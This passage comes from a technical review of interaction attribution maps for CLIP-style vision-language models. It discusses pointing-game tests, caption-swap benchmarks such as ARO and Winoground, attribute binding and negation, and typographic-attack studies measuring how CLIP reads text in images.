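Baniecki and colleagues also used the test to compare models, applying FIxLIP to each. With ViT-B/32, SigLIP 2 scored between 0.89 and 0.90 and CLIP between 0.81 and 0.85. Part of this gap may come from the patch grids. CLIP's grid is 7 × 7, so the borders between the four pictures run through the middle row and column, and 13 of the 49 patches show parts of more than one picture. SigLIP 2 used a slightly larger image with an 8 × 8 grid, so the borders fall between patches. With ViT-B/16, both models have a 14 × 14 grid, and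 SigLIP 2 still scored higher, at 0.86 to 0.88 against 0.81 to 0.82 for CLIP.

Even this comparison doesn't use the same captions for every model. For the SigLIP models, Baniecki and colleagues left out captions with "goldfish" or "ipod", and only three of the ten four-object combinations contain neither. They take the result to mean that FIxLIP explains SigLIP 2 more faithfully than CLIP. But the score compares a map with the layout of the collage, not with the model's behaviour, so SigLIP 2 may instead link words to the right pictures more consistently. Its training with automatically produced boxes might explain this, but among the larger ViT-L/16 models, SigLIP 2 scored about the same as the original SigLIP, which had no such training.

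### Maps that miss the box

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, describes the pointing game as a human-centric evaluation. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) contrasts it with tests that alter the image. The pointing game checks whether a map highlights what an annotator considered important, while tests that alter the image check whether it highlights what the classifier uses. A map can therefore be plausible to people without being faithful to the classifier, or the reverse. Running both tests can reveal that a classifier gets good results in an unexpected way.

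Suppose a model matches photographs to the word "racket" mainly by the tennis court and hardly uses the racket itself. A faithful map should put most of its weight on the court, so its energy on the racket might be 0.10. A method that always outlined the named object, regardless of what the model used, might reach 0.90. The misleading method would then rank first in the pointing game. A low score can mean that the method failed or that it correctly showed a model relying on context. A high score is most informative when other tests have already shown that the method is faithful.

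Interaction-CAM's maps may be plausible but unfaithful. In the deletion tests on OpenAI's model, its ranking of image patches was no better than a random one. Yet its peak falls inside the box in 54.6% of COCO pairs, compared with 34.9% for InteractionLIME. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because deletion ranks patches for the whole caption, while the pointing game uses only one word. exCLIP did best on images in both tests, which makes it more likely that its agreement with the boxes reflects the model.

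The scores also vary widely between models. Moeller and colleagues tested five other unmodified ViT-B/16 models, trained on different collections of web data. Their median energies on COCO were between 38.5 and 49.4, compared with 72.3 for OpenAI's model. Further training on COCO's captions raised their scores. The images, boxes and method were the same, so box size can't explain the difference. The five models may rely more on an object's surroundings, or they may have moved more of their information about the object to other positions by the second-last layer, where exCLIP reads its values.

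This uncertainty also affects the failure analysis. Moeller and colleagues sorted the COCO pairs with an energy below 0.2, about 200 per model, into five categories:

- scenes whose contents usually occur together (about half of the failures in all three models)
- attributions that spill over the edge of the box
- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- objects that the model mistook for something else
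- difficult or unusual scenes

Spillover, which the paper treats as only a slight disagreement with the annotators, is partly a result of the threshold. If a box covers 2% of the image, an energy of 0.19 is more than nine times chance but still counts as a failure, so small objects are probably over-represented among failures. Only a small fraction of failures involved covered objects, mistaken identities or unusual scenes.

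The large share of scenes with related contents among the failures suggests that CLIP confuses things that appear together, but it would help to know how common such scenes are among the successes. COCO contains many sports grounds, kitchens and bathrooms. If half of the high-scoring pairs also came from these scenes, such scenes would be no more likely to fail than others. The positive values for the wrong object's box support the conclusion, but they come from the same method.

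Editing the images would show whether the error is in the model or the map. Suppose the map for "racket" highlights the court. If painting out the court lowers the score but painting out the racket does not, the map is right. If the score falls mainly when the racket is painted out, the map has assigned the value to the wrong region. The experiment would be manageable with so few pairs per model.

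### Printed names in the test images

When an object's name is written inside its box, a box test also can't show whether the model recognised the object or read the name, because both would score a hit. The clearest case in COCO is the stop sign. Another image shows a sweet in plastic packaging, with "gummy hot dog" both on the label and in the captions.

For *COCO-Text*, Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) had people mark and transcribe the writing in 63,686 COCO images. In *StacMR*, Mafla, Rezende and colleagues (2020) found legible printed English text in 17,237 (27%) of these. They had captions for 10,683 of the images with legible text, and in 1,738 (16%) of those the writing shared a word with at least one of the five captions, not counting very common words such as "the". Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that this overlap occurs in about 4.4% of COCO images.

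This figure is too high for exCLIP's test because it counts any shared word, such as "park" on a street sign, not only the object's name, and because it accepts a match in any of five captions, whereas the test uses one at a time. It is also too low in some respects, because it omits handwriting, partial matches like "dollar" and "doll", and text the annotators missed. Veit and colleagues found that their annotators had marked 84% of the legible text that experts found in a sample. Most of the images also differ from exCLIP's test images, since over 92% of the captioned images come from COCO's training split and exCLIP used the validation split.

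Even so, reading text in the images can explain only a small part of exCLIP's results on COCO. If 4.4% of the test pairs contained the object's name in print, and all of them were hits only because of the writing, accuracy without these hits would still be about 75%. Veit and colleagues found writing in almost all traffic and sports scenes but rarely in nature scenes with animals, yet animals such as sheep, bears and elephants had the highest average energy in one of the models that Moeller and colleagues tested. There is no similar count of shared words for Flickr30k. A text detector found writing in 10.5% of its images, compared with 12.9% of the captioned COCO images, so reading probably explains no more of the results there.

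These low figures also limit what box tests can show about reading. COCO's creators did not choose its images for their text, so few images contain the printed name of the object being tested. A model that always linked the caption word to the printed name instead of the object would lose only a few points of accuracy.

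## Tests that change the caption

A researcher can also leave the image alone and change the caption. Replacing "dog" with "horse" in "a dog on a beach" produces an ordinary caption that is wrong for the picture, which avoids the masking tests' problem with unnatural inputs. Deleting "dog" would instead leave "a on a beach", which people rarely write.

The image embedding also stays exactly the same. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, replacing caption b with caption b′ changes the CLIP score by

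g(a) · (h(b′) − h(b))

Part of this change may not depend on the picture. If captions about horses score lower than captions about dogs with almost any image, replacing "dog" with "horse" will lower the score even for a picture that CLIP can't interpret. Scoring both captions against a set of unrelated images would measure this effect.

### Replacing the name of an object

A hard negative caption is plausible but false in one detail. Moeller and colleagues made hard negatives for exCLIP by hand, replacing one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a different but reasonable one, and also with the automatic procedure behind HNC. For each pair of original and altered captions, they measured the change in the CLIP score and compared the attribution between the object's box and the original noun with that between the same box and the replacement.

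On COCO, the score and the attribution to the box each fell in 95.2% of cases. (A share of 95.2% is impossible with exactly 100 pairs, so the final count was probably slightly different.) On HNC, the score fell in 89.1% of cases, but the attribution fell in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of the HNC pairs, the score fell but the attribution to the box did not.

This gap has several possible causes. exCLIP's maps fit the boxes less well on HNC, so some of the lost attribution may have been outside the box. Later tokens also draw on earlier ones, so replacing "dog" in "dog chasing ball" changes the vectors at "chasing" and "ball", which can lower the score through those words' links to the image. The new noun may also lower the score with any picture, an effect that exCLIP leaves out of its map. Comparing the totals of the two whole maps would help narrow down the cause. If the total falls as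 much as the score, the change is in the map but outside the noun's links with the box.

Some of the automatic replacements may also have been true. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) had a vision-language model check 1,000 automatically written phrases that were meant to be false against their images, and it judged 24.6% correct. Their phrases came from a different procedure, and the model often disagreed with people, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for HNC. It is still a reason to trust the few hand-made COCO captions more.

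The COCO result is good evidence that the link between a noun and a box depends on the noun. It doesn't show that CLIP penalises wrong nouns, a further conclusion that Moeller and colleagues draw from comparing objects within one image. If changing "dog" to "horse" lowers the attribution from 0.10 to 0.01, the wrong noun still adds to the score, so it isn't penalised. A model could also pass the test by recognising which things are in the picture, without recognising their colours or actions.

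### Swapping and shuffling words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with captions that contain the right words in the wrong places. Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), has more than 50,000 cases. In 28,748 cases, the model has to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Another 23,937 cases swap the two objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The images are crops that contain both objects.

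CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the attribute cases and 63% of the relation cases, where guessing gives 50%. In the word-order tests, it had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. It succeeded for 46% of COCO captions and 59% of Flickr30k captions, where guessing gives 20%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that models like CLIP often treat a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order and which words belong together.

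"When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words" also explains why earlier evaluations had missed the models' insensitivity to word order. When the words of every caption in COCO and Flickr30k were shuffled, most models still found the right image almost as often as before. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging them gave a similar result. A training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can reach a low loss without learning what the order means.

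Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding captions with swapped words as extra wrong answers. Their model, NegCLIP, reached 71% on attributes, 81% on relations, and 86% and 91% on two word-order tests. Some of this improvement may not depend on the images, because a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" from the text alone and can learn to recognise scrambled sentences. Swapping the two sides of a relation also changes which object the caption names first, and that order alone can affect the score. A replacement makes a natural-looking test only if somebody might write the new caption.

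Later benchmarks control for this better, and CLIP still does badly on them. In *ABE-CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the ViT-B/16 model on three sets of captions with swapped attributes. It scored 61.9% on the attribute part of ARO, 64.9% on the attribute swaps in SugarCrepe, whose false captions are fluent and sensible, and 63.2% on 3,213 COCO captions with two colour words swapped. The larger ViT-L/14 did slightly worse on all three.

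### Adding a false detail

Kargi and colleagues added a false detail to a true description instead of replacing a true detail. They took a short phrase from an image's caption, such as "a horse", and appended another thing or a relation, with one error in the addition. For a picture of a man on a horse, the longer text might be "a horse and a man under a horse". They call such texts half-truths. People checked every addition in the final set of 1,437 comparisons and discarded those that were true or ambiguous.

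A model passes if it gives the short true text a higher score than the half-truth. On the main set of 509 comparisons with COCO images, CLIP passed in 34.0% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It passed in 40.2% of cases when the false detail was a thing and 27.8% when it was a relation. When a different language model generated the false details, CLIP's overall pass rate was 28.6%, and with images from another collection it was 36.1%. NegCLIP passed in 53.8% of cases on the main set, but only 45.5% of the relation cases in that set.

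CLIP might score longer texts higher regardless of content, so Kargi and colleagues added a stricter measure. The model must score the short text below the version with a true addition and above the version with a false one. A model that always scores longer texts higher fails this test, as does one that always scores shorter texts higher. CLIP got the order right in 18.9% of cases overall and 11.8% for relations, while random scores would get it right in 16.7%. Because the short text must fall between the other two, a model could fail even if it always scored the true addition above the false one. Kargi and colleagues do not report that direct comparison.

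A wrong noun lowers the score in 95% of Moeller and colleagues' COCO pairs, while a wrong addition usually raises it. The two results are compatible if matches raise CLIP's score more than mismatches lower it. Replacing "dog" with "horse" removes a match, whereas adding a false detail leaves the existing matches in place and may add another. In the relation cases, "a man under a horse" mentions a man who is in the picture, so the addition could raise the score if the model ignores the relation. Similarly, "a blue car" partly matches a red car. These results make it unlikely that the negative links in exCLIP's maps reflect a strong and reliable penalty.

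The dual-encoder design doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on short phrases, each paired with a version that contains one error, and left the architecture and the scoring unchanged. The new model, CS-CLIP, passed 76.4% of the main half-truth test and 79.2% of its relation cases. When they left out the paired false phrases but kept the rest of the training, it passed only 47.7%. The fine-tuning also lowered average accuracy in classifying images from 63.6% to 59.9%.

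### A red cube and a yellow cylinder

Attribute binding means connecting an attribute with the object it describes. As with "a white bird", links from both words to the same patch don't show that CLIP has done this. For an image of a red cube next to a yellow cylinder, with the caption "a red cube and a yellow cylinder", the map might link both "red" and "cube" to the cube's patch. A model that detects colours and shapes separately could produce the same two links as one that detects a red cube.

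Two invented models illustrate the difference. Each object fills one patch, and scores are given in hundredths above the CLIP score for blank inputs. The model without binding adds 6 when a colour word matches a patch's colour and 8 when a shape word matches its shape. The model with binding adds 4 and 6 for these matches, plus another 4 when the colour and shape words form a phrase that describes the patch.

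| Invented model | Link of "red" with the cube's patch | Link of "cube" with the cube's patch | Gain for the true caption | Gain with the colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without binding | 6 | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| With binding | 6 | 8 | 28 | 20 |

The links are the values FIxLIP would give at p = 0.5. In the model with binding, "red" adds 4 at the cube's patch when "cube" is hidden and 8 when it is visible, so the average is 6. exCLIP would give the same values if the extra 4 behaves like a product of the two words, because integrated gradients split such an effect equally between them. The two models therefore have identical links between patches and words and identical scores for the true caption, and differ only in their response to "a yellow cube and a red cylinder".

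A table of patch-word pairs cannot show the extra 4. FIxLIP's separate entry for the two words "red" and "cube" hints at binding, since it would be 2 in the model with binding and 0 in the other. But two words can also interact for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as "red cube" being a more familiar phrase than "yellow cube".

For a picture this simple, a user could measure the missing term directly. With the four words and the two objects as the only players, there are 64 possible masks and 12 combinations of two words and one object. The user could score all 64 masks with only 4 versions of the image and 16 of the caption, then compute every effect exactly. The masked inputs would still be unnatural, so swapping the colours in the caption would be a sensible additional test.

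A better swap test adds an image of a yellow cube and a red cylinder. Subtracting the total score of the two wrong pairings from that of the two correct ones cancels any general preference for one caption or image. Winoground, a hand-made set of 400 such cases, is stricter because it requires each correct pairing to score higher than both wrong ones. Kargi and colleagues report that CLIP met this requirement in 7.8% of cases, compared with the 16.7% expected if the four scores were random. CLIP probably falls below chance because one caption often scores higher with both images, which is enough to fail.

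Negation raises the same problem. In "a street with no cars", a model that handles "no" correctly should give a lower score when cars are visible. Suppose a patch with a car and the word "cars" interact by +5 when "no" is hidden and by −5 when it is visible. FIxLIP's entry for the patch and "cars" is then 2 at p = 0.3 and −2 at p = 0.7, so its sign depends on p, as with the three-person vote. A box test would also count the correct negative link as a failure.

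Real CLIP models probably respond to "no" much less than this. Kargi and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy at 30.6% on NegBench, a negation benchmark, and none of the 18 other CLIP-style models they tested exceeded 37.2%. Fine-tuning helped much more with swapped attributes and relations in the ARO benchmark than with negation.

### Context inside a single token

A reasonable objection to the argument about the cube is that exCLIP takes its values from near the end of the text encoder, where the vector at "cube" may already contain "red". A single entry for "cube" and a patch could then reflect a match with a red cube, even though the table contains only pairs. *TIE* (2026) supports the idea that this mixing starts early. It finds that attention between an attribute and an object in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder indicates whether they belong together, even after controlling for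 the distance between the two words.

Because of the causal mask that *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes, a word's vector can mix in information only from earlier words. In "a red cube and a yellow cylinder", the vector at "red" cannot contain information about "cube". In "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", it can contain information about the wrong object, the cylinder. Zhang and colleagues find that "red" in this second caption tends to match patches of the cylinder, possibly because the cylinder is the only object named before it. Their map compares final patch and token vectors, which CLIP's score doesn't use, so it illustrates the mixing of words better than it explains the score.

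The reply therefore shows that an entry for "cube" could include binding, but the entry alone can't show how much. Recomputing the entry with "red" changed to "yellow" in the caption would give some indication. If the entry for "cube" and its patch hardly changes, the colour contributed little to it.

An embedding may also contain information that has no effect on the score. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's final embeddings to name the colour of a given object in a two-object scene. The scenes came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The classifiers picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% of the time from the text embedding, even though the tested combinations of colour and object were absent from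 their training data. Yet CLIP scored the true caption above one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time, and exactly 50% of the time on another synthetic dataset.

For comparison with the classifier results, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to recognise which colours were present without connecting them to objects. Classifiers on these embeddings still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. High accuracy is therefore possible without training that rewards binding, which makes the 100% for text weaker evidence of binding than it seems. The 96% for images is 30 points above its comparison figure, twice the gap for text.

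Their attempt to repair the score provides more convincing evidence. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the text embeddings by a single matrix, which they trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix cannot add information about the caption missing from its embedding, so CLIP had already encoded which colour belonged to which object, but its similarity score mostly did not reflect this. The improvement was smaller on ordinary photographs, from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test.

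*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the geometry of CLIP's embedding space prevents it from representing attribute binding correctly. The CLEVR result, however, suggests that one vector per input is enough for simple scenes with two objects. It may not be enough for crowded scenes, since the accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image classifiers fell to around 60% as they added objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) also finds far more binding information across all the patch vectors than in the single summary vector that CLIP's score uses. A classifier that uses all the patches recovered 92.2% of the binding information.

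Zhang and colleagues tried to use the patches directly. Their method, ABE-CLIP, compares each word with the five patches it matches best and combines the average with the ordinary CLIP score. It also supplies the connection between colour and object that the original scoring misses. A grammar program first identifies which attribute belongs to which object. The method then moves the vector at "cube" towards "red" and away from "yellow", and adds the vector at "cube" to the one at "red".

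| Model (ViT-B/16) | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe attribute swaps | COCO colour swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with ABE-CLIP | 67.1% | 64.9% | 66.3% |
| FG-CLIP | 64.7% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| FG-CLIP with ABE-CLIP | 84.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

FG-CLIP is a related model whose training also matched image regions with phrases. The method improved FG-CLIP by 11 to 20 percentage points, but improved plain CLIP by at most 5. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of the ordinary score by trying several values on the test sets. They suspect that plain CLIP's patch and word vectors correspond too poorly for the method to work, which is plausible because CLIP's training did not use those vectors.

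## Tests with text rendered in the image

In one of the FIxLIP maps by Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest link joins the caption token "doll" to an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". They comment that one could call the model "right for the wrong reasons". The link suggests that CLIP may have matched a word in the caption to similar letters in the image.

The map alone can't confirm this. Hiding the patch removes the letters together with everything else in the square. Six letters inside one patch of ViT-B/32 are only about five pixels wide each, so the encoder may have made out "doll" and little more. The strongest single link also may not contribute the most, because the doll itself may cover many patches whose weaker links with "doll" add up to more. Baniecki and colleagues present their other maps of pictures with writing as "intriguing examples", so these maps don't show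 how often such links occur.

### Reading by the image encoder

Goh and colleagues (2021) attached a sheet of paper with the word "iPad" to an apple, and CLIP's prediction shifted from the fruit towards the written word. Researchers now call adding a misleading word to an image a typographic attack. Goh and colleagues also found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) recounts this work and measures how well CLIP reads.

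One test used images of 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters, all rendered on a white background. CLIP picked the matching text out of 20,000 candidates 76% of the time for the English words and 62% of the time for the random strings. CLIP had probably never seen most of these strings, so it can't have learned each one as a whole, and its image encoder must represent letters or groups of letters to some extent. This makes a partial match between "doll" and "dollar" plausible, although the test counted only exact matches.

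In another test, Materzyńska and colleagues left out the text encoder and compared photographs with pictures of written category names. CLIP with ViT-B/32 matched a photograph to its written name 15.6% of the time for 365 kinds of places and 10.6% for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. Matching the same photographs to category names with the text encoder, as usual, gave 37.3% and 56.7%. The image encoder therefore places a picture of a written word somewhat near photographs of the thing it names, but matching them this way is much less reliable than matching through the text encoder.

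They then tried to separate reading from recognition by training a matrix that reduces CLIP's embeddings from 512 coordinates to 256. The matrix was trained to keep the matches between photographs and category names and discard those between pictures of words and their text. Accuracy on pictures of English words fell from 76% to 1%, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 57% to 50%, so the two abilities are largely separable in the final embedding. On 180 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, the same matrix raised accuracy in naming the object from 49.4% to 77.2%, although it had been trained only with digitally added text.

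### Handwritten notes next to objects

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested 99 CLIP-like models on a larger set of typographic attacks. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it, such as a clock with the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 words. In a second version, the researchers painted over the word in the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In a third version, they put the word back in a printed font. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the written word.

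| Model and training data | Writing erased | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Across all 99 models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and print by 36. The note is present in every version, so its shape and colour can't explain these drops.

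The two-way choice also helps to rule out the explanation that the writing merely confuses the encoder. If that were all it did, accuracy should not fall much below 50%, the level of guessing. OpenAI's models score well below that, so they must respond to which word is on the note. The evidence is weaker for a model that scores 75%, since it could get that score by guessing on half of the photographs and answering the rest correctly. A fourth version, with a word that is neither of the two options, would show which explanation is right for these models.

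Models mostly make errors on the same photographs whether the text is handwritten or printed. Models with more than 90% accuracy on the erased version made errors on an average of 359 photographs with handwriting, and on 341 of these with print as well. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digitally added text is a good substitute for real writing. Researchers testing interaction maps can therefore edit the words in existing photographs instead of taking new ones.

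Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Models with smaller patches also tended to be more susceptible, which would make sense if smaller patches preserve more detail in the letters. The two LAION-2B models in the table give the clearest comparison of patch sizes, because the other models that Westerhoff and colleagues compared also differ in size. If patch size is the cause, a map of ViT-B/16 should show more influence from the written text than a map of ViT-B/32.

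Training data made a larger difference. Ten ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team trained on different datasets scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the handwritten notes. The model trained on CommonPool, a large pool of web data, scored 88.7%. A model trained only on the CommonPool pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model had scored highly reached 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection passes on the OpenAI model's susceptibility to text in images. A plausible reason is that a model that responds to such text gives high scores to captions that repeat words in their images.

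An encoder can still hold information about the object when its CLIP score is higher for the written word. LLaVA, a multimodal language model, uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution. On the handwritten notes, that encoder's CLIP scores identify the object in only 33.9% of cases, while the largest LLaVA version in the study answered correctly in 84.9% and a smaller version in only 58.4%. The comparison is not exact, because LLaVA also receives the encoder's patch vectors. Still, the results suggest that the object is often recoverable from the encoder's output and that the comparison with the caption gives too much weight to the writing.

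### Attention heads that carry writing

Researchers have also identified parts of the encoder that attend to text in the image. Each attention layer of a vision transformer has several heads, which determine how much each position takes in from the others. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention to the patches that fell on the text. They studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. In ViT-B, a few heads had unusually high shares, all in the second half of the network.

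In the same part of the network, the class token begins to represent the written word clearly. Hufe and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on the token's vector after each layer. One named the object in an ImageNet picture, and the other named a different category written over the picture. Object accuracy rose gradually across the layers. Word accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models.

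A head could attend to text without affecting the result, so Hufe and colleagues tested heads in order of their attention to text. They switched each one off by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on unmodified images fell by a full percentage point. For comparison, they also ran a program that detects and blurs text in images.

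| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Misleading word, unchanged model | Misleading word, heads off | Misleading word, text blurred | Word recognition, before and after switching heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5%, 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8%, 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5%, 51.3% |
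| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1%, 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8%, 54.5% |

Hufe and colleagues switched off the heads on 1,000 photographs with real handwritten notes, a different kind of image from those they had used to select the heads, and accuracy improved by 12 to 17 percentage points. They also tried leaving the heads on and varying how the class token's attention was split between itself and the patches. The more attention went to the patches, the more the model's predictions matched the written word. This is good evidence that the heads pass information about the writing to the class token.

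Switching off these heads reduced word recognition in every model, but recognition stayed well above zero, so they are probably not the only heads that carry information about written words. Recognition fell least in ViT-H and ViT-G, the same two models in which blurring the text protected the prediction much better than switching off heads. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if other heads in ViT-H and ViT-G also carry this information.

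An exCLIP map could make the link between a caption word and printed letters look too weak. exCLIP assigns its values at the second-last layer, but the most text-sensitive head in ViT-B is about halfway through the network, so the class token may already have collected much of the information about the writing. That part of the score would be assigned to the class token's row of the table rather than to the patch that shows the word. FIxLIP avoids this problem because it hides the pixels themselves.

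A user could also compute the FIxLIP map again with the text heads switched off. If CLIP had matched "doll" with the letters of "dollar", the link should weaken. But the altered model would still be able to read some text, so a link that remained would not prove that the letters were irrelevant.

### Reading in ordinary photographs

Typographic attacks show how CLIP responds to a misleading word placed next to an object, but not how much it relies on writing in unaltered photographs. The most informative result on that reliance from Hufe and colleagues is a control experiment, in which applying the blurring program to unmodified ImageNet pictures changed the accuracy of each of the five models by less than 0.3 percentage points. Yet the same program recovered between 79% and 90% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words, so it was clearly finding and removing most of the added text.

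CLIP can therefore be strongly affected by text in an image and still perform a particular task almost as well without it. The result covers 100 ImageNet categories, and few pictures of animals or household objects have their category name printed on them. It also measures only which category scores highest, and that can stay the same while the scores change. The result may be different for web captions, because many of them repeat words that appear in the image. Still, the ImageNet result is a reason not to assume that CLIP used text to recognise an object just because the picture contains some.

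Unaltered photographs sometimes trigger the text heads. In ViT-B, the head that puts the largest share of its attention on added text also attends strongly to patches of some original ImageNet pictures. Hufe and colleagues inspected these pictures by hand and found incidental writing such as watermarks and copyright tags.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that text in images can also distort similarity scores between two images, which rely on the same kind of encoder as image-caption scores. PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model further trained on radiology images and captions, rated pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar because both carried text annotations. A classifier built on its representations wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans from the more varied of two sources (only about 10 of 25 scans). In their truck test, which used CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, adding a logo to every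 picture had lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the features in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.0% with the logo and 85.2% on the original pictures, so those features had not helped the classifier recognise these trucks.

### Erasing and replacing the text

To test whether an interaction map reflects CLIP reading text or recognizing objects, a researcher should change only the writing in the image. In the invented shop-window example from the deletion tests, the photograph shows loaves of bread and a "BREAD" sign, and the caption is "fresh bread for sale". The researcher first computes a map for the original photograph, then one for each of three edited copies. The first copy has the letters erased but the board intact, the second has "SHOES" in place of "BREAD" in the same size and colour, and the third has the original sign but an equally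 large area erased elsewhere.

The three copies are necessary because a fall in the link between "bread" and the sign could have more than one cause:

| Edit | If CLIP reads the sign | If CLIP recognises the loaves | If any edit disturbs the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase "BREAD", keep the board | The link between "bread" and the sign mostly disappears | The links between "bread" and the loaves hold up | All links with "bread" weaken |
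| Replace "BREAD" with "SHOES" | The link disappears, and the word "shoes" in a new caption gains a link with the sign | The links with the loaves hold up | All links weaken, and "shoes" gains none |
| Erase an equal area elsewhere | Little change | Little change, if the area misses the loaves | The links weaken about as much as when the letters disappear |

If the link with the sign remains after its letters are removed, CLIP was responding to the board itself, perhaps because such boards often hang in bakeries. The table also omits the possibility that CLIP relies on shelves and counters, since editing the writing can't distinguish this from recognising the loaves. Telling them apart requires further copies of the image with the loaves or the shop removed.

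Replacing the word is more informative than erasing it because the replacement should both lower the score with the original caption and raise the score with a caption that matches the new word. As in the swap test with the cube and the cylinder, the researcher can score both photographs against both captions to measure how much the matching word helps. Suppose the photograph with "BREAD" scores 0.30 with the bread caption and 0.18 with a shoe caption, while the photograph with "SHOES" scores 0.22 and 0.25. The effect of the matching word is then (0.30 − 0.22) − (0.18 − 0.25) = 0.15. The maps show whether this change comes from the links between the caption words and the sign.

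Different replacements for the word "dollar" in the image could also show whether CLIP linked it to "doll" by spelling or by meaning. "Dolphin" shares its first three letters with "doll" but means something different, while "money" is close in meaning to "dollar" but doesn't share those letters. If the link remains with "dolphin" and disappears with "money", CLIP matched letters. Another test is to replace "doll" with "puppet" in the caption. "Puppet" has a similar meaning but doesn't resemble "dollar", so a link based on spelling should disappear, while links to the doll in the image should largely remain.

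This test can miss CLIP's reading when the text and another part of the image support the same word. In the earlier invented game with two patches, one patch could show the sign and the other a loaf. With the word "bread", the score is 0.25 if either patch is visible and 0.27 if both are. Erasing the letters therefore lowers the score by only 0.02, even though the sign would raise it by 0.10 if the loaf were missing. The map also changes misleadingly, because erasing the letters raises the loaf's link with "bread" at p = 0.7 from 0.044 to 0.10. A copy with the loaf removed and the sign left in place would reveal the reading, because its score would still be 0.25.

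Painting over letters in the background colour removes them from a sticky note or a plain board, but a textured surface needs inpainting. Blurring leaves a smudge, which may itself suggest writing. Letters often cross patch borders, so the researcher should add up the links for every patch the word touches. Only changes larger than the variation between repeated FIxLIP runs would count.

Baniecki and colleagues published interaction maps for images that contain writing but did not report erasing or replacing the writing. Materzyńska, Westerhoff, Hufe and their colleagues varied the writing but measured accuracy rather than computing interaction maps. Because none of these studies systematically compared interaction maps as the writing changed, the link between "doll" and "dollar" remains a well-founded suspicion.

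Much of the material for a systematic test already exists. Westerhoff and colleagues provide each photograph in three versions, with a handwritten word, with the word erased and with the word printed. A researcher would only have to add a version with a different word and one with another area erased. At about 7,100 masked images per map, testing five versions of 100 photographs would take about 3.6 million masked images. This is a lot of computation, but in proportion to the experiments Baniecki and colleagues have already run. The test's main weakness would be that sticky notes with unrelated words are rare in real photographs. It should also include signs and labels that match the objects around them, since maps are hardest to interpret in these cases.

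### Legitimate reading and shortcuts

Matching a caption to an image sometimes requires reading text in the image. In "a sign that says no left turn", the last three words refer to the writing, so a strong link between them and the letters is correct grounding. A model that recognised signs but could not read could not prefer this caption to "a sign that says no right turn". Street names, book titles and brand names in captions also require reading.

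A useful criterion is whether the caption would still be true if the writing changed. Replacing "left" with "right" on the sign makes the first caption false, so its score should fall. Replacing "BREAD" with "SHOES" above a pile of loaves leaves "loaves of bread" true, so a large fall in its score would mean that CLIP had relied on the sign as a shortcut. By this criterion, the link between "bread" and the sign in the same photograph is legitimate for "a sign advertising bread" but questionable for "loaves of bread", although a map may look the same for both captions.

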